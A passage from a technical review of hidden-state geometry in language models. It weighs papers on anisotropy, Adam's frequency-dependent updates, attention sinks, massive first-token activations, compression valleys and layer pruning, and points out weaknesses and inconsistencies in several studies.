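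ByT5 works on bytes, so it has no long list of rare words to push away during training, but it was among the most anisotropic models that Godey and colleagues tested. Rare words may contribute to anisotropy in ordinary language models, but they aren't necessary for it.

### Adam's unequal steps

There is also an arithmetic problem with the drift, because the changes to the vectors always sum to zero. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first token is correct, the three vectors change by +0.3h, −0.2h and −0.1h (times η). These changes cancel because the probabilities sum to one. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, conclude that plain gradient descent moves the vectors apart without moving their mean.

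Nearly all large language models use a different optimiser, Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient, called the second moment, and divides each update by its square root. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that a token's second moment is roughly proportional to how often the token occurs in the training text, with an average R² of 0.85 across the linear fits. A token that occurs a hundredth as often therefore gets updates ten times as large for the same gradient. If the third token in the example occurs a hundredth as often as the other two, its change becomes −1.0h. The changes then add up to −0.9h instead of zero, so the mean moves. This calculation leaves out Adam's averaging of gradients over time.

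They tested this by changing only that one feature. Coupled Adam replaces the second moments of the individual token vectors with their average over the vocabulary, so that all tokens take steps on the same scale. The other parameters still use standard Adam. They trained GPT-2-style models of three sizes on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens, with three random seeds each. These are the results for 20 billion tokens:

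| Parameters | Optimiser for token vectors | Mean-norm ratio | Correlation with word-similarity ratings | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | Adam | 0.82 | 0.05 | 3.03 |
| 125 million | Coupled Adam | 0.03 | 0.57 | 2.97 |
| 355 million | Adam | 0.82 | 0.05 | 2.79 |
| 355 million | Coupled Adam | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.75 |
| 760 million | Adam | 0.73 | 0.03 | 2.68 |
| 760 million | Coupled Adam | 0.01 | 0.58 | 2.65 |

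The square of the mean-norm ratio approximates the average cosine between token vectors, so in the smallest model Coupled Adam reduced that cosine from about 0.67 to almost 0. With standard Adam, the same model's mean-norm ratio rose from 0.67 after 5 billion tokens to 0.82 after 20 billion, as one would expect if the drift accumulates during training. Coupled Adam improved test loss only slightly, and hardly at all after 5 billion tokens. Its effect on the geometry, however, is as clear as any in this debate, because the models in each pair differ in only one feature of the optimiser.

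The experiment explains why the token vectors share a direction, but not why the hidden states do. The derivation assumes weight tying, meaning that the model uses one matrix as both its embedding and its unembedding, as GPT-2 does. Shifting the output vectors then also shifts the input vectors, so every token enters the model with a common component. Pythia keeps the two matrices separate. Adding the same vector v to all its output vectors adds the same amount, v·h, to every score, and softmax cancels it, so neither the predictions nor the gradients that reach the hidden states change. A shift in Pythia's unembedding therefore cannot cause the cosine of 0.8 between its hidden states. Adam might still affect the hidden states through the input vectors or the weights inside the layers, but the zero-sum argument does not cover those.

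The optimiser can't explain the differences between models either, since Pythia and Llama were both trained with Adam or a close variant. Models trained with the newer optimiser Muon provide only a limited test of the optimiser's effect, because Adam is usually still used to train their token vectors.

Other training settings also matter. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger batches consistently raise the effective rank of the unembedding, and that reducing weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, substantially lowers it. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token vectors of six recent large models and found that those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model. An explanation that covers every model trained with Adam would have to allow for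 differences that large.

### Frequent tokens and flat neighbourhoods

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, by Bernas and colleagues, also attributes anisotropy mainly to word frequency, but its explanation centres on frequent words. The paper first examines how much a token's vector moves between checkpoints late in training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, the vectors of frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and average distance from the centre. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues treat the movement as a sample of the positions a token can occupy, and infer that the model mostly encounters frequent tokens within small neighbourhoods.

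If the vectors lie on a curved manifold, a small enough piece of it is nearly flat. On a circle of radius 1, a point 0.1 along the circle is only about 0.005 from the tangent line, and a point 0.01 along is about 0.00005 from it. In general, for a small distance t along the surface, the distance from the tangent shrinks like t². The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of an error signal and the input to that matrix, so directions in which the inputs hardly vary receive hardly any gradient. Training therefore strengthens the tangent directions more than the others. Later layers then depend on them more, which strengthens them again, and residual connections carry the result to later layers. The derivation holds only for small neighbourhoods and early training.

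To test it, they took ten models, fitted a few main directions to each model's early hidden states, and used these as a stand-in for the tangent directions. They then compared how much of the gradient fell along these directions with how much fell along an equal number of perpendicular ones. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, the main directions received 21 times as much gradient energy per direction as the perpendicular ones in the first 30 percent of training, and 2.3 times as much in the last 30 percent. Removing the main directions from the gradients raised an isotropy score by 24 percent early in training, while removing the perpendicular ones lowered it by 0.2 percent. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, often more strongly.

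The controls match the main directions in number but not in variance, which weakens the result considerably. The gradient is a product of the error signal and the input, so a direction with 20 times the input variance receives about 20 times the gradient energy even if the error signals are pure noise. The main directions are defined as the ones in which the early inputs vary most. A better control would shuffle the error signals among the tokens, or compare directions of equal variance. The comparison with random directions also uses only 20 random sets, so its p-value cannot go below 1/21, or about 0.048, and many of the results are exactly at that minimum.

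The experiment also subtracts the mean from the hidden states before computing the gradients. Its results can therefore only describe how unevenly the gradients, and perhaps the hidden states, vary around their mean. They don't measure the direction the hidden states share, so they can't explain a high average cosine.

### What attention does to a shared direction

Godey and colleagues studied the attention mechanism in a single untrained transformer block with random weights. They added the same vector to every input and gradually increased its length. At every length, the outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs. As the vector got longer, more of the attention weight also went to a few tokens.

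A little algebra shows why. Let qᵢ be the query of token i and kⱼ the key of token j before the addition. The added vector changes every query by the same vector Q and every key by the same vector K, so the score becomes

(qᵢ + Q)·(kⱼ + K) = qᵢ·kⱼ + Q·kⱼ + qᵢ·K + Q·K

For a given token i, softmax compares the scores across all j. The last two terms are the same for every j and cancel. The second term remains and is the same for every i. A long shared vector therefore makes all tokens attend to the same few others, those whose keys lie along Q.

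For trained models, Godey and colleagues examined checkpoints of MultiBERT, a replication of BERT. During training, the average query and average key of an attention head came to point in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. Attention scores grew in magnitude and attention became sharper. They suggest that training favours sharp attention, which makes the queries and keys drift, and that this may explain the anisotropy of the hidden states.

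The algebra above shows that the average key cannot affect attention, because both terms that contain K cancel. An average query that lines up with the average key raises all the scores equally. It sharpens attention only if the individual keys also vary along that direction, which the alignment of the averages doesn't establish. The checkpoints also don't establish whether sharp attention or drift came first, since the queries and keys are computed from hidden states that may already have a shared mean. There is good evidence that sharp attention and drift develop together, but much weaker evidence that one causes the other.

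Attention could also raise the cosine more simply, by averaging. In an untrained model the attention weights are nearly equal, so each token receives roughly the same average of all value vectors. For example, 100 token vectors with length 1 and random directions have a mean with a squared length of about 0.01. If we ignore the feed-forward and normalisation steps and assume that each layer adds a randomly rotated copy of the mean to every token, the squared length of the mean doubles in each layer, because the copy is nearly perpendicular to the old mean in a space with many dimensions. The differences between the tokens stay the same. After 7 layers the squared length of the mean is 1.28 and the average cosine is 0.56. After 12 layers the average cosine is 0.98.

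This is a version of rank collapse, in which the hidden states of all tokens in an input converge on one direction as depth increases. Noci and colleagues showed in 2022 that rank collapse makes the gradients of the query and key weights vanish at the start of training, and that scaling down what each block adds, by an amount that depends on the number of layers, prevents the collapse. Scaling also prevents it in the toy example. If each of 12 layers adds the rotated mean divided by √12, the squared length grows by a total factor of 2.6 instead of 4,096, and the cosine ends at about 0.03.

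Rank collapse makes the tokens of one input similar to each other but not to those of other inputs, because each input has its own mean. This fits well with a discrepancy that Schulte and Rügamer note in earlier work on Llama. Another group compared tokens within one prompt and found that their cosine similarity rises across the layers, while Schulte and Rügamer compared the last tokens of different prompts and found that it stays flat.

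Attention can still enlarge a component that all inputs share, if something else has created it. If every token vector starts with the same small component, averaging over 100 tokens preserves that component and cancels most of what differs between tokens. Attention then adds nearly the same vector to every token in every input. This would also explain the slightly raised cosine in the untrained block.

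### Models without attention

State-space models offer a more direct test. The best known, Mamba, replaces attention with a recurrent state, a running summary of the text that each layer updates at every token. Like transformers, Mamba has a residual stream, and it trains with the same loss. If attention causes anisotropy, Mamba's hidden states should be more evenly spread than a transformer's.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, found that they are. They compared about 500,000 hidden states from Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B with as many from Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B, which process text with the same tokenisers. The transformers had a much lower IsoScore, and a single direction carried far more of their variance. Jamba2, a hybrid, provides a comparison within one model. The share of its variance along the largest direction rose after each attention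 layer and fell again over the Mamba layers that followed. (The paper also says that IsoScore rises after the attention layers. That would mean a more even spread, so it is probably a slip.)

The hybrid is strong evidence that attention layers concentrate the variance. It is weaker evidence about the shared direction, because IsoScore and the share of variance in the largest direction both measure spread around the mean. A few massive activations can also produce a dominant direction, as in the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, so the concentration in transformers may come from a handful of tokens and not from hidden states in general. The concentration also doesn't seem to put more factual information in the largest directions. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed those directions, their ability to read facts out of the hidden states declined about equally in both types of model.

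Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, report what looks like the opposite result. They found severe anisotropy in Mamba-130M, with an average cosine of up to 0.9999 between sentences. However, they measured a layer's internal recurrent state, while Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured the residual stream. Wagh and Singh attribute the anisotropy to the weights through which every token enters the recurrent state. Because these weights are the same for every token, they push the state in much the same direction each time, and this bias accumulates. A classifier trained on these states assigned all 1,043 test sentences to the same class.

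Their figures conflict for the layer's outputs, which are closer to what enters the residual stream. For outputs averaged over a sentence, a table gives a cosine of 0.9966 on a standard set of sentence pairs, while a plot for ten unrelated sentences gives 0.453. The choice of sentences probably explains some but not all of the gap. RoBERTa, a transformer, scored 0.984 on the same standard pairs, so such a high cosine is not unique to Mamba.

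A large shared direction can arise without attention or a stack of layers. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (Wang, 2026) describes a language model that has no attention and only one layer, which it applies again at every token to a single state vector of 2,496 numbers. Over a text, the mean of the state vectors has length 107, and a typical state vector has length 132. The shared-mean formula predicts an average cosine of (107/132)², or 0.66. Wang measured about 0.65 between states far apart in the text, and about 0 after subtracting the mean. (The paper describes the mean as 58 percent of the typical length, but its own figures give 81 percent.)

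To see what the shared direction does, Wang also passed the mean state through the unembedding on its own. It predicted commas, "and", "the" and other very frequent tokens. The model seems to use it as a default prediction, which each context then adjusts. A separate learned bias for each token could supply the same default, so Wang added one to a smaller version of the model. The mean state shrank by only 6 percent. Either training puts little pressure on the model to move the default prediction into the biases once the state supplies it, or the shared direction also does something else. Wang did not test how removing the shared direction changes the predictions.

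### Causes that can act together

Much of the dispute comes from claims that are stronger than the evidence for them. Self-attention can't be necessary for a shared direction if ResNet-50 and Wang's model have one, or sufficient if MiT has none. The claim that the softmax loss alone makes the token vectors drift contradicts Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's zero-sum result. The loss can still contribute to drift when training uses Adam, because Adam makes the loss's opposing pushes on the vectors unequal.

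The weaker claims are compatible because they concern different steps. In a model with tied weights, such as GPT-2, Adam can shift all the token vectors in one direction, so that every hidden state starts with a common component. Attention can then enlarge this component by averaging, and the final LayerNorm can remove it or leave it in place. The mechanism that Bernas and colleagues propose could operate alongside these steps, because it affects the variation around the mean. No experiment has measured how much each step contributes within a single model. A reasonable start would be to train a Pythia-sized model with and without Coupled Adam and record the average cosine before and after every attention block and the final LayerNorm.

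Even then, the difference between an average cosine of 0.8 in Pythia and 0.2 in Llama and Mistral would need a separate explanation. One possible explanation is that Pythia's attention and feed-forward blocks have bias terms, while Llama and Mistral lack them. These terms add the same learned vectors to every token regardless of the text, which directly creates a shared direction. But a high average cosine doesn't require bias terms, since CodeLlama and Gemma-3 also lack them and reach 0.97 and 0.997.

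## The oversized first token and the compressed middle layers

Most large language models have massive activations in a few tokens. In their middle layers, the hidden state of the first token is often a thousand times as long as those of the other tokens. In Qwen3-0.6B, massive activations were enough to reduce the effective rank of a middle layer to about 1.

### Four values among 40,000

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They ran short sentences through Llama 2 7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. At a middle layer, one sentence produced about 40,000 values with a median size of 0.2, and the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. As a rough definition, a massive activation is larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

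In Llama 2 7B, massive activations always occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B and GPT-2, only the first token had them. In Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, they reached 7,100 and also occurred at words such as "and" and "of". Massive activations therefore differ from rogue dimensions, which are large for most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues also searched Llama 2 7B for coordinates that were large in many tokens and layers, and found ten, none of which was 1415 or 2533.

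The values appeared abruptly in layer 2 and hardly changed until layer 30 of 32. They also depended little on the text. Across 100 long passages, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these values by overwriting them only at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised the perplexity of Llama 2 13B on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their average over many texts also changed almost nothing. The model depends on the values but not on their variation between texts, so they work like a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of the input.

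### How a spike forms

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out where massive activations come from. They call a token that has them a spike token. (The two first authors named Sun are different people.)

The process begins with the first token, which can attend only to itself. Softmax over a single score always gives a weight of 1, so the attention output is the same linear function of the token's normalised hidden state in every prompt. In the models studied, this function turns the first token towards a particular direction, s. Which word comes first makes little difference. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65 percent of the vocabulary becomes a spike token in first position, but the same words rarely do so elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks behave similarly because many attention heads in the early layers make them attend mostly to themselves.

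A feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along s. In Llama models the block has this form:

FeedForward(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is close to x for large positive x and close to 0 for large negative x. Where SiLU(x) is close to x, the block multiplies two linear functions of h, so its output grows with the square of h. For the few coordinates k that have massive activations in Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the output is approximately

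output_k ≈ λ_k (s·h)²

with a very large λ_k and nearly the same direction s for every such coordinate. A normalised hidden state with 4,096 coordinates has length 64. If it points in a random direction, (s·h)² averages 1. If its cosine with s is 0.5, s·h is 32 and the square is 1,024. The same weights therefore give a well-aligned token a value about a thousand times as large as an ordinary token's.

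The formula also implies that the affected coordinates become large together and in a fixed ratio, since λ₁/λ₂ doesn't depend on the token. The figures from 2024 fit this well. The four values in Llama 2 7B come from two tokens and two coordinates, and the ratio between the coordinates is 1.69 for one token (2,622/1,547) and 1.68 for the other (802/477).

In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 adds the spike to the residual stream. The spike persists because each later layer only adds to the running sum, and these additions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike in the same coordinates. Near the end, the feed-forward block of layer 31 cancels the spike by adding values of nearly the same size with the opposite sign. Massive activations therefore occur only in the intermediate layers.

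### From spike to attention sink

A normalisation layer rescales the hidden state before attention receives it, so attention never receives the raw value of 2,557. Suppose a first token has 2,557 and −1,507 in its two spike coordinates and about 0.2 everywhere else. Its length is about 2,970. Ignoring the learned gains, RMSNorm rescales it to length 64, so the two large values become 55 and −32 and the others about 0.004. The normalised coordinates of an ordinary token are around 1 in size. Normalisation turns the spike token into a sparse vector, with two large values and the rest near zero. Because the ratio of those two values is fixed, this vector is nearly the same for every spike token in every text.

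The token's key is a matrix times this vector, so the key hardly varies either. A head can learn queries that score highly against this nearly constant key. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in layers after the spike, scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while scores for spike tokens were slightly positive. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which turns such a gap into a large difference in attention. If 999 tokens score −8 and the first token scores 1, the first token receives 89 percent of the attention.

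A token that attracts this much attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. A sink can be useful because attention weights must sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, models direct this surplus attention to the first token. Some heads have no sink, and their queries lie closer to the keys of ordinary tokens.

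### Which layer and which weights

Two other papers look for the origin of the spike, and the findings agree on the layer for most models. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, also place it in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, place it in layer 7 of Qwen3 8B and layer 4 of Qwen2.5 7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report the same two layers, plus a further contribution in layer 5 of Qwen2.5 7B.

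Results conflict on where the spike begins in the 8B models of the Llama 3 generation, and the conflict is unresolved. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prevented the spike in Llama 3 8B by removing one feed-forward output in the first layer. Mao and colleagues locate it in the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Shi and colleagues report layer 6 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version. The models differ, and the papers use different criteria for where a spike begins, but a jump of several hundred times should be obvious under any criterion.

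The papers also attribute the spike to different weights. Mao and colleagues trace it to one coordinate of the input to the feed-forward block, which is coordinate 894 in Llama 3.2 1B. For the first token of one random sequence, this coordinate was 8.8, while all others were below 2 in absolute value. When they fed the block random vectors and moved the largest value to coordinate 894, the block produced massive activations. Moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not have this effect. They also derive that if one input coordinate x is large enough, the output approaches x² times a fixed mixture of the columns of W_down. For coordinate 894, a single column accounts for 99.98 percent of the squared mixing weights, and that column already has the shape of the spike.

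Mao and colleagues also object to the assumption that SiLU leaves its inputs nearly unchanged. If it did, the vectors before and after SiLU would have a cosine near 1. The cosine is 0.97 in Llama 2 7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B, and they consider the assumption approximately valid in just one of six models. This is a fair objection to the approximation but a weaker one to the mechanism, because the cosine covers thousands of intermediate values, most of which may have nothing to do with the spike. SiLU only has to leave the few relevant values nearly unchanged, and Mao and colleagues derive the same growth with the square of the input.

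Shi and colleagues argue that the normalisation layer just before the feed-forward block also contributes to the spike. They found that this layer's learned gains amplify the first token much more than other tokens. In Qwen3 4B, removing the layer shrank the spike, while removing the feed-forward block made it fade in deeper layers.

These accounts could well describe the same process. A large gain could make one coordinate of the first token large, and the direction s could lie mostly along that coordinate. Comparing s in Llama 2 7B with coordinate 310, which Mao and colleagues identify in that model, would check this directly.

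The details of the feed-forward block can't be essential to producing large activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models whose feed-forward blocks were single linear layers, and others that had only attention layers. The largest activations still reached 688 in the former and 637 in the latter, though they grew gradually over several layers instead of in one jump.

### One long vector and the entropy of a layer

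Skean and colleagues found a dip in matrix entropy in the middle layers of Pythia, also called a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that massive activations cause both this valley and attention sinks. They ran 7,500 grade-school maths problems through six models: Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. In each layer they measured the length of the first token's hidden state, the matrix entropy of the prompt, and the sink rate. The sink rate is the share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention on average.

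All three changed at nearly the same depth. As the first token's length rose to 1,000 to 10,000 times the others, the entropy fell below 0.5 and the sink rate approached 1. From one layer to the next, changes in length and changes in entropy had a correlation of −0.9. The correlation between length and sink rate was weaker, at 0.58. In two Pythia models, the three effects appeared together after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. In Gemma 7B, the first token is long from the start, and the same imbalance develops because the other tokens shrink.

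The link between length and entropy is a matter of algebra. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the hidden states x₀, x₁, … of one prompt, without centring. The squared length of Xv, for a vector v of length 1, is the total squared length of the hidden states along v. The square of the largest singular value, σ₁², is the highest total that any direction can reach, so it is at least the total along x₀:

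σ₁² ≥ |x₀|² + Σ |xᵢ|² cos²θᵢ = M + αR

The sum runs over the other tokens, and θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀. M is the squared length of the first token and R the total squared length of the others. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others line up with the first. Dividing by the total squared length gives a lower bound on the share of the largest direction:

p₁ ≥ p = (M + αR) / (M + R)

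If the largest share is at least p, the entropy is highest when the remaining 1 − p is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions, where r is the rank of X. For the large p that a spike produces, this gives

entropy ≤ −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) ln(r − 1)

If one token has length 1,000 and the other 999 have length 1, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 999. Even if every other token is perpendicular to the first, p is 1,000,000 / 1,000,999, so one direction contains 99.9 percent of the squared length. The entropy is at most 0.0148 and the effective rank at most 1.015. Yet the other 999 vectors could all be perpendicular to each other, in which case their effective rank without the first token would be 999. Centring wouldn't help, because subtracting the mean changes the first token's length by only about 0.1 percent.

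In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the bound almost equals the measured entropy. Nearly all of it comes from M, and the alignment of other tokens with the first contributes little. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues assume there is one spike token and note that several might point in several different directions. The 2026 findings suggest that this is a minor problem, since spike tokens point in almost the same direction.

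The same arithmetic applies to entropy across prompts, which Skean and colleagues computed after averaging each prompt's token vectors into one. In a 100-token prompt, a first token of length 1,000 contributes a vector of length 10 to the average, while 99 randomly oriented tokens of length 1 together contribute one of about 0.1. If the first token's vector is the same in every prompt after the spike forms, all prompts have nearly the same average, and uncentred entropy across them is also low. Here centring would help, because it would remove the shared vector.

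### What remains without the spike

Because the bound applies to a set of vectors that includes the first token, it doesn't show whether the other tokens become more alike in the middle layers. The simplest test is to drop the first token and compute the entropy again. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead stopped the spike from forming by deleting only what the feed-forward block adds to the first token in the layer where the spike arises.

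In Llama 3 8B, this kept the first token's length to at most twice that of the other tokens. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate, which had been between 0.85 and 1, dropped to zero. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, the spike builds up in stages. Deleting one stage weakened the compression, and deleting all of them eliminated it.

It is less clear how much variety an entropy of 0.5 represents. The text gives these values in bits, and 0.5 bits would be an effective rank of only 1.4, hardly less compressed than before. The plots, however, label the entropy as normalised, which probably means a fraction of its maximum. For a 200-token prompt, 0.4 to 0.5 of the maximum corresponds to an effective rank of about 8 to 14. On either reading, the hidden states still concentrate in a few directions when the spike is removed. Part of this concentration must come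 from the direction that ordinary tokens share, because the mean isn't subtracted before the entropy is computed.

In the first section's measurements of Qwen3-0.6B, however, the valley disappeared once every token's vector had the same length, and the middle layer used more directions than the last one. Those measurements pool tokens from 256 passages, so individual prompts could still become compressed.

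Rescaling is also closer to what the model does, because each normalisation layer rescales every token separately. A long first token therefore doesn't make the others any smaller for the next block. In the example with 1,000 tokens, the first token's share of the squared length falls from 99.9 to 0.1 percent after normalisation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the middle layers as a phase in which the model compresses information, and connect this with how useful those layers are for classification. The spike alone is poor evidence of such compression, because it can bring the entropy close to zero without removing any information about the other tokens.

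Deleting the spike doesn't always eliminate sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention models in which sinks persisted after the compression was gone. Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token in Llama 3.2 1B, which removed its massive activations. The average share of attention that the first token received in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46. Some of that 0.46 would remain without a sink, because the first token can attend only to itself and the second only to the first two tokens. In a ten-token sentence, evenly spread attention would give the first token an average share of 0.29.

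### Bias, by-product or harmful rigidity

Researchers disagree about whether the spike is good for the model. Sun, Chen and colleagues consider it a useful bias that the model learns because the architecture doesn't provide one. To test this, they trained models with extra key and value vectors that act as explicit biases in attention, and these models developed no massive activations. The type of bias may matter, because OpenAI's GPT-OSS models still develop spikes. Each of their attention heads has a learned score that can absorb attention, but no value vector to go with it.

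Sun, Canziani and colleagues regard the spike as a by-product of pre-normalisation, the usual arrangement in which the model normalises only a copy of the running sum. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, changing one part at a time. In the table, the sink ratio is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of the text receives, on average, more than 30 percent of the attention.

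| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise each block's output as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Add a gate to each head that depends on the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Compute the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

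The second and third rows show that sinks don't need large spikes. The last row shows that large spikes don't need sinks either, since the spikes became ten times as large while most sinks disappeared. None of these changes made the perplexity worse. These results are strong evidence that spikes and sinks are separate phenomena, although they are closely linked in ordinary pre-normalised models. They don't contradict the 2024 ablations, because a trained model can depend completely on a constant that a differently built model would never need.

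These models would also be the best test of the compression valley, because they work well with much smaller spikes, whereas deleting the spike from an existing model may break it. The paper reports their perplexity, sinks and activation sizes, but not their matrix entropy.

The first token's oversized hidden state is nearly identical for all inputs, and Shi and colleagues think this makes attention too rigid to adapt to context. They set some of the token's coordinates to zero before attention, choosing those with the largest normalisation gains. In a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B, the average over five benchmarks rose from 64.4 to at most 64.9. The score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, rose more, from 66 to 74, when they masked 70 percent of the coordinates. In a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, however, masking without further training slightly lowered all five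 scores.

That is weak evidence that the rigidity is harmful. A bias is supposed to be constant, so the first token's lack of information about the text isn't a defect in itself. Masking every coordinate in Qwen3 4B cut the five-benchmark average to 37.9, and Shi and colleagues themselves conclude that it is better to weaken sinks than to remove them.

### Spikes in models with few full-attention layers

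Hybrid models allow a more specific test of what the spike is for. They replace most full-attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text, as Mamba does. Spikes should appear near the remaining full-attention layers if they serve to create attention sinks, but could appear anywhere if pre-normalisation alone produces them.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the second pattern. The study covered five kinds of linear attention in models with one full-attention layer in every 12. For the token that received the most attention, the largest value in each stretch of linear layers occurred just before the full-attention layer in at least 99.4 percent of cases. A residual stream that grows with depth would also peak there, but control tokens showed the pattern less strongly. Su and colleagues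 got better evidence by training small models with a single full-attention layer at different depths and finding that the spike moved with that layer.

In one model, layer 11 wrote the large value into a single coordinate, the token became a sink in layer 12, and an update of the opposite sign in layer 12 then removed most of the value. The spikes lasted longer with more full-attention layers. In a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model, activations between two spikes averaged 18 percent of the smaller spike when one layer in 12 had full attention and 78 percent when one in 3 did. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has full attention, and the spikes merge into the long plateau that Sun, Chen and colleagues first described. The pattern also appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters.

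These results suggest that the spike is not only a by-product of pre-normalisation, because the hybrids use pre-normalisation in every layer. Pre-normalisation lets large values accumulate, but full attention seems to determine where. Gates on the full-attention outputs shrank the spikes considerably but did not remove them, so even a model with another way to suppress a head's output still has smaller spikes.

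The hybrids also depend on their spikes. When Su and colleagues deleted the four largest coordinates of the first token before each full-attention layer in six models, mean accuracy over ten tasks fell by 22 to 64 percent of its original value. The loss was small on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning (from 70.1 to 66.8 percent on average), but accuracy fell from 36.9 to 4.3 percent on the hardest of three tests of finding an item in a long text. Deleting four random coordinates had little effect in the two models where they tried it. When they instead kept the spikes large between full-attention layers, average accuracy on four retrieval tasks rose from 35.3 to 37.1 percent. If a persistent, unchanging first token were harmful, accuracy should have fallen.

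### How far the explanation goes

No other large-scale regularity in hidden states has a mechanism worked out in this much detail. For Llama 2 7B, researchers have identified the block that writes the spike, the spike's coordinates and the block that cancels it, and a proof connects the spike to the low entropy. The mechanism could also explain, without appealing to next-token training, why Pythia has a clear entropy dip and BERT doesn't. In BERT the first token can attend to the whole input, and normalisation acts on the running sum itself, so BERT lacks two of the conditions that produce a spike in Pythia.

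But the mechanism explains mostly the geometry of one or a few tokens, and doesn't explain why the rest share a direction. The average cosine of 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B came from the last tokens of different prompts, which usually have no spike.

It also describes weights that have already been trained. Mao and colleagues state that they can't explain why training selects one particular coordinate as the trigger, and its position differs from model to model with no known rule. The architecture alone is enough to predict that a new pre-normalised transformer with ordinary softmax attention will probably develop a spike at its first token in an early layer, but the spike's size is much harder to predict. In the 7-billion-parameter models, turning off weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, and doubling the training data lowered it to 1,848.

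## Adjacent layers that are almost the same

The spike in the first token hardly changes across the middle layers. The hidden states of ordinary tokens do change, but only slightly from one layer to the next. This led two groups to ask in 2024 whether models need all their layers, since deleting a layer whose output is almost identical to its input should do little harm.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, gave each layer a score called Block Influence:

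Block Influence = 1 − average cosine between the hidden state entering the layer and the one leaving it

They deleted the layers with the lowest scores, joined the remaining layers and did no further training. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) instead deleted a block of consecutive layers. They measured the angle between the last token's hidden states before and after each possible block, and removed the block with the smallest angle. Then they "healed" the models with a small amount of fine-tuning on web text.

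### How many layers a model can lose

Gromov and colleagues tested the shortened models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25 percent. Accuracy stayed almost flat as they removed more layers, then dropped suddenly to chance. It fell after they removed 45 to 55 percent of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models.

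Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers and used 13 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | without 9 of 32 layers | Llama 2 13B | without 10 of 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| XSum (writing a summary) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Average of all 13 | 47.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 | 50.5 |

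(For the larger model's MMLU score after deletion, the paper's introduction gives 52.2 instead of 54.7.)

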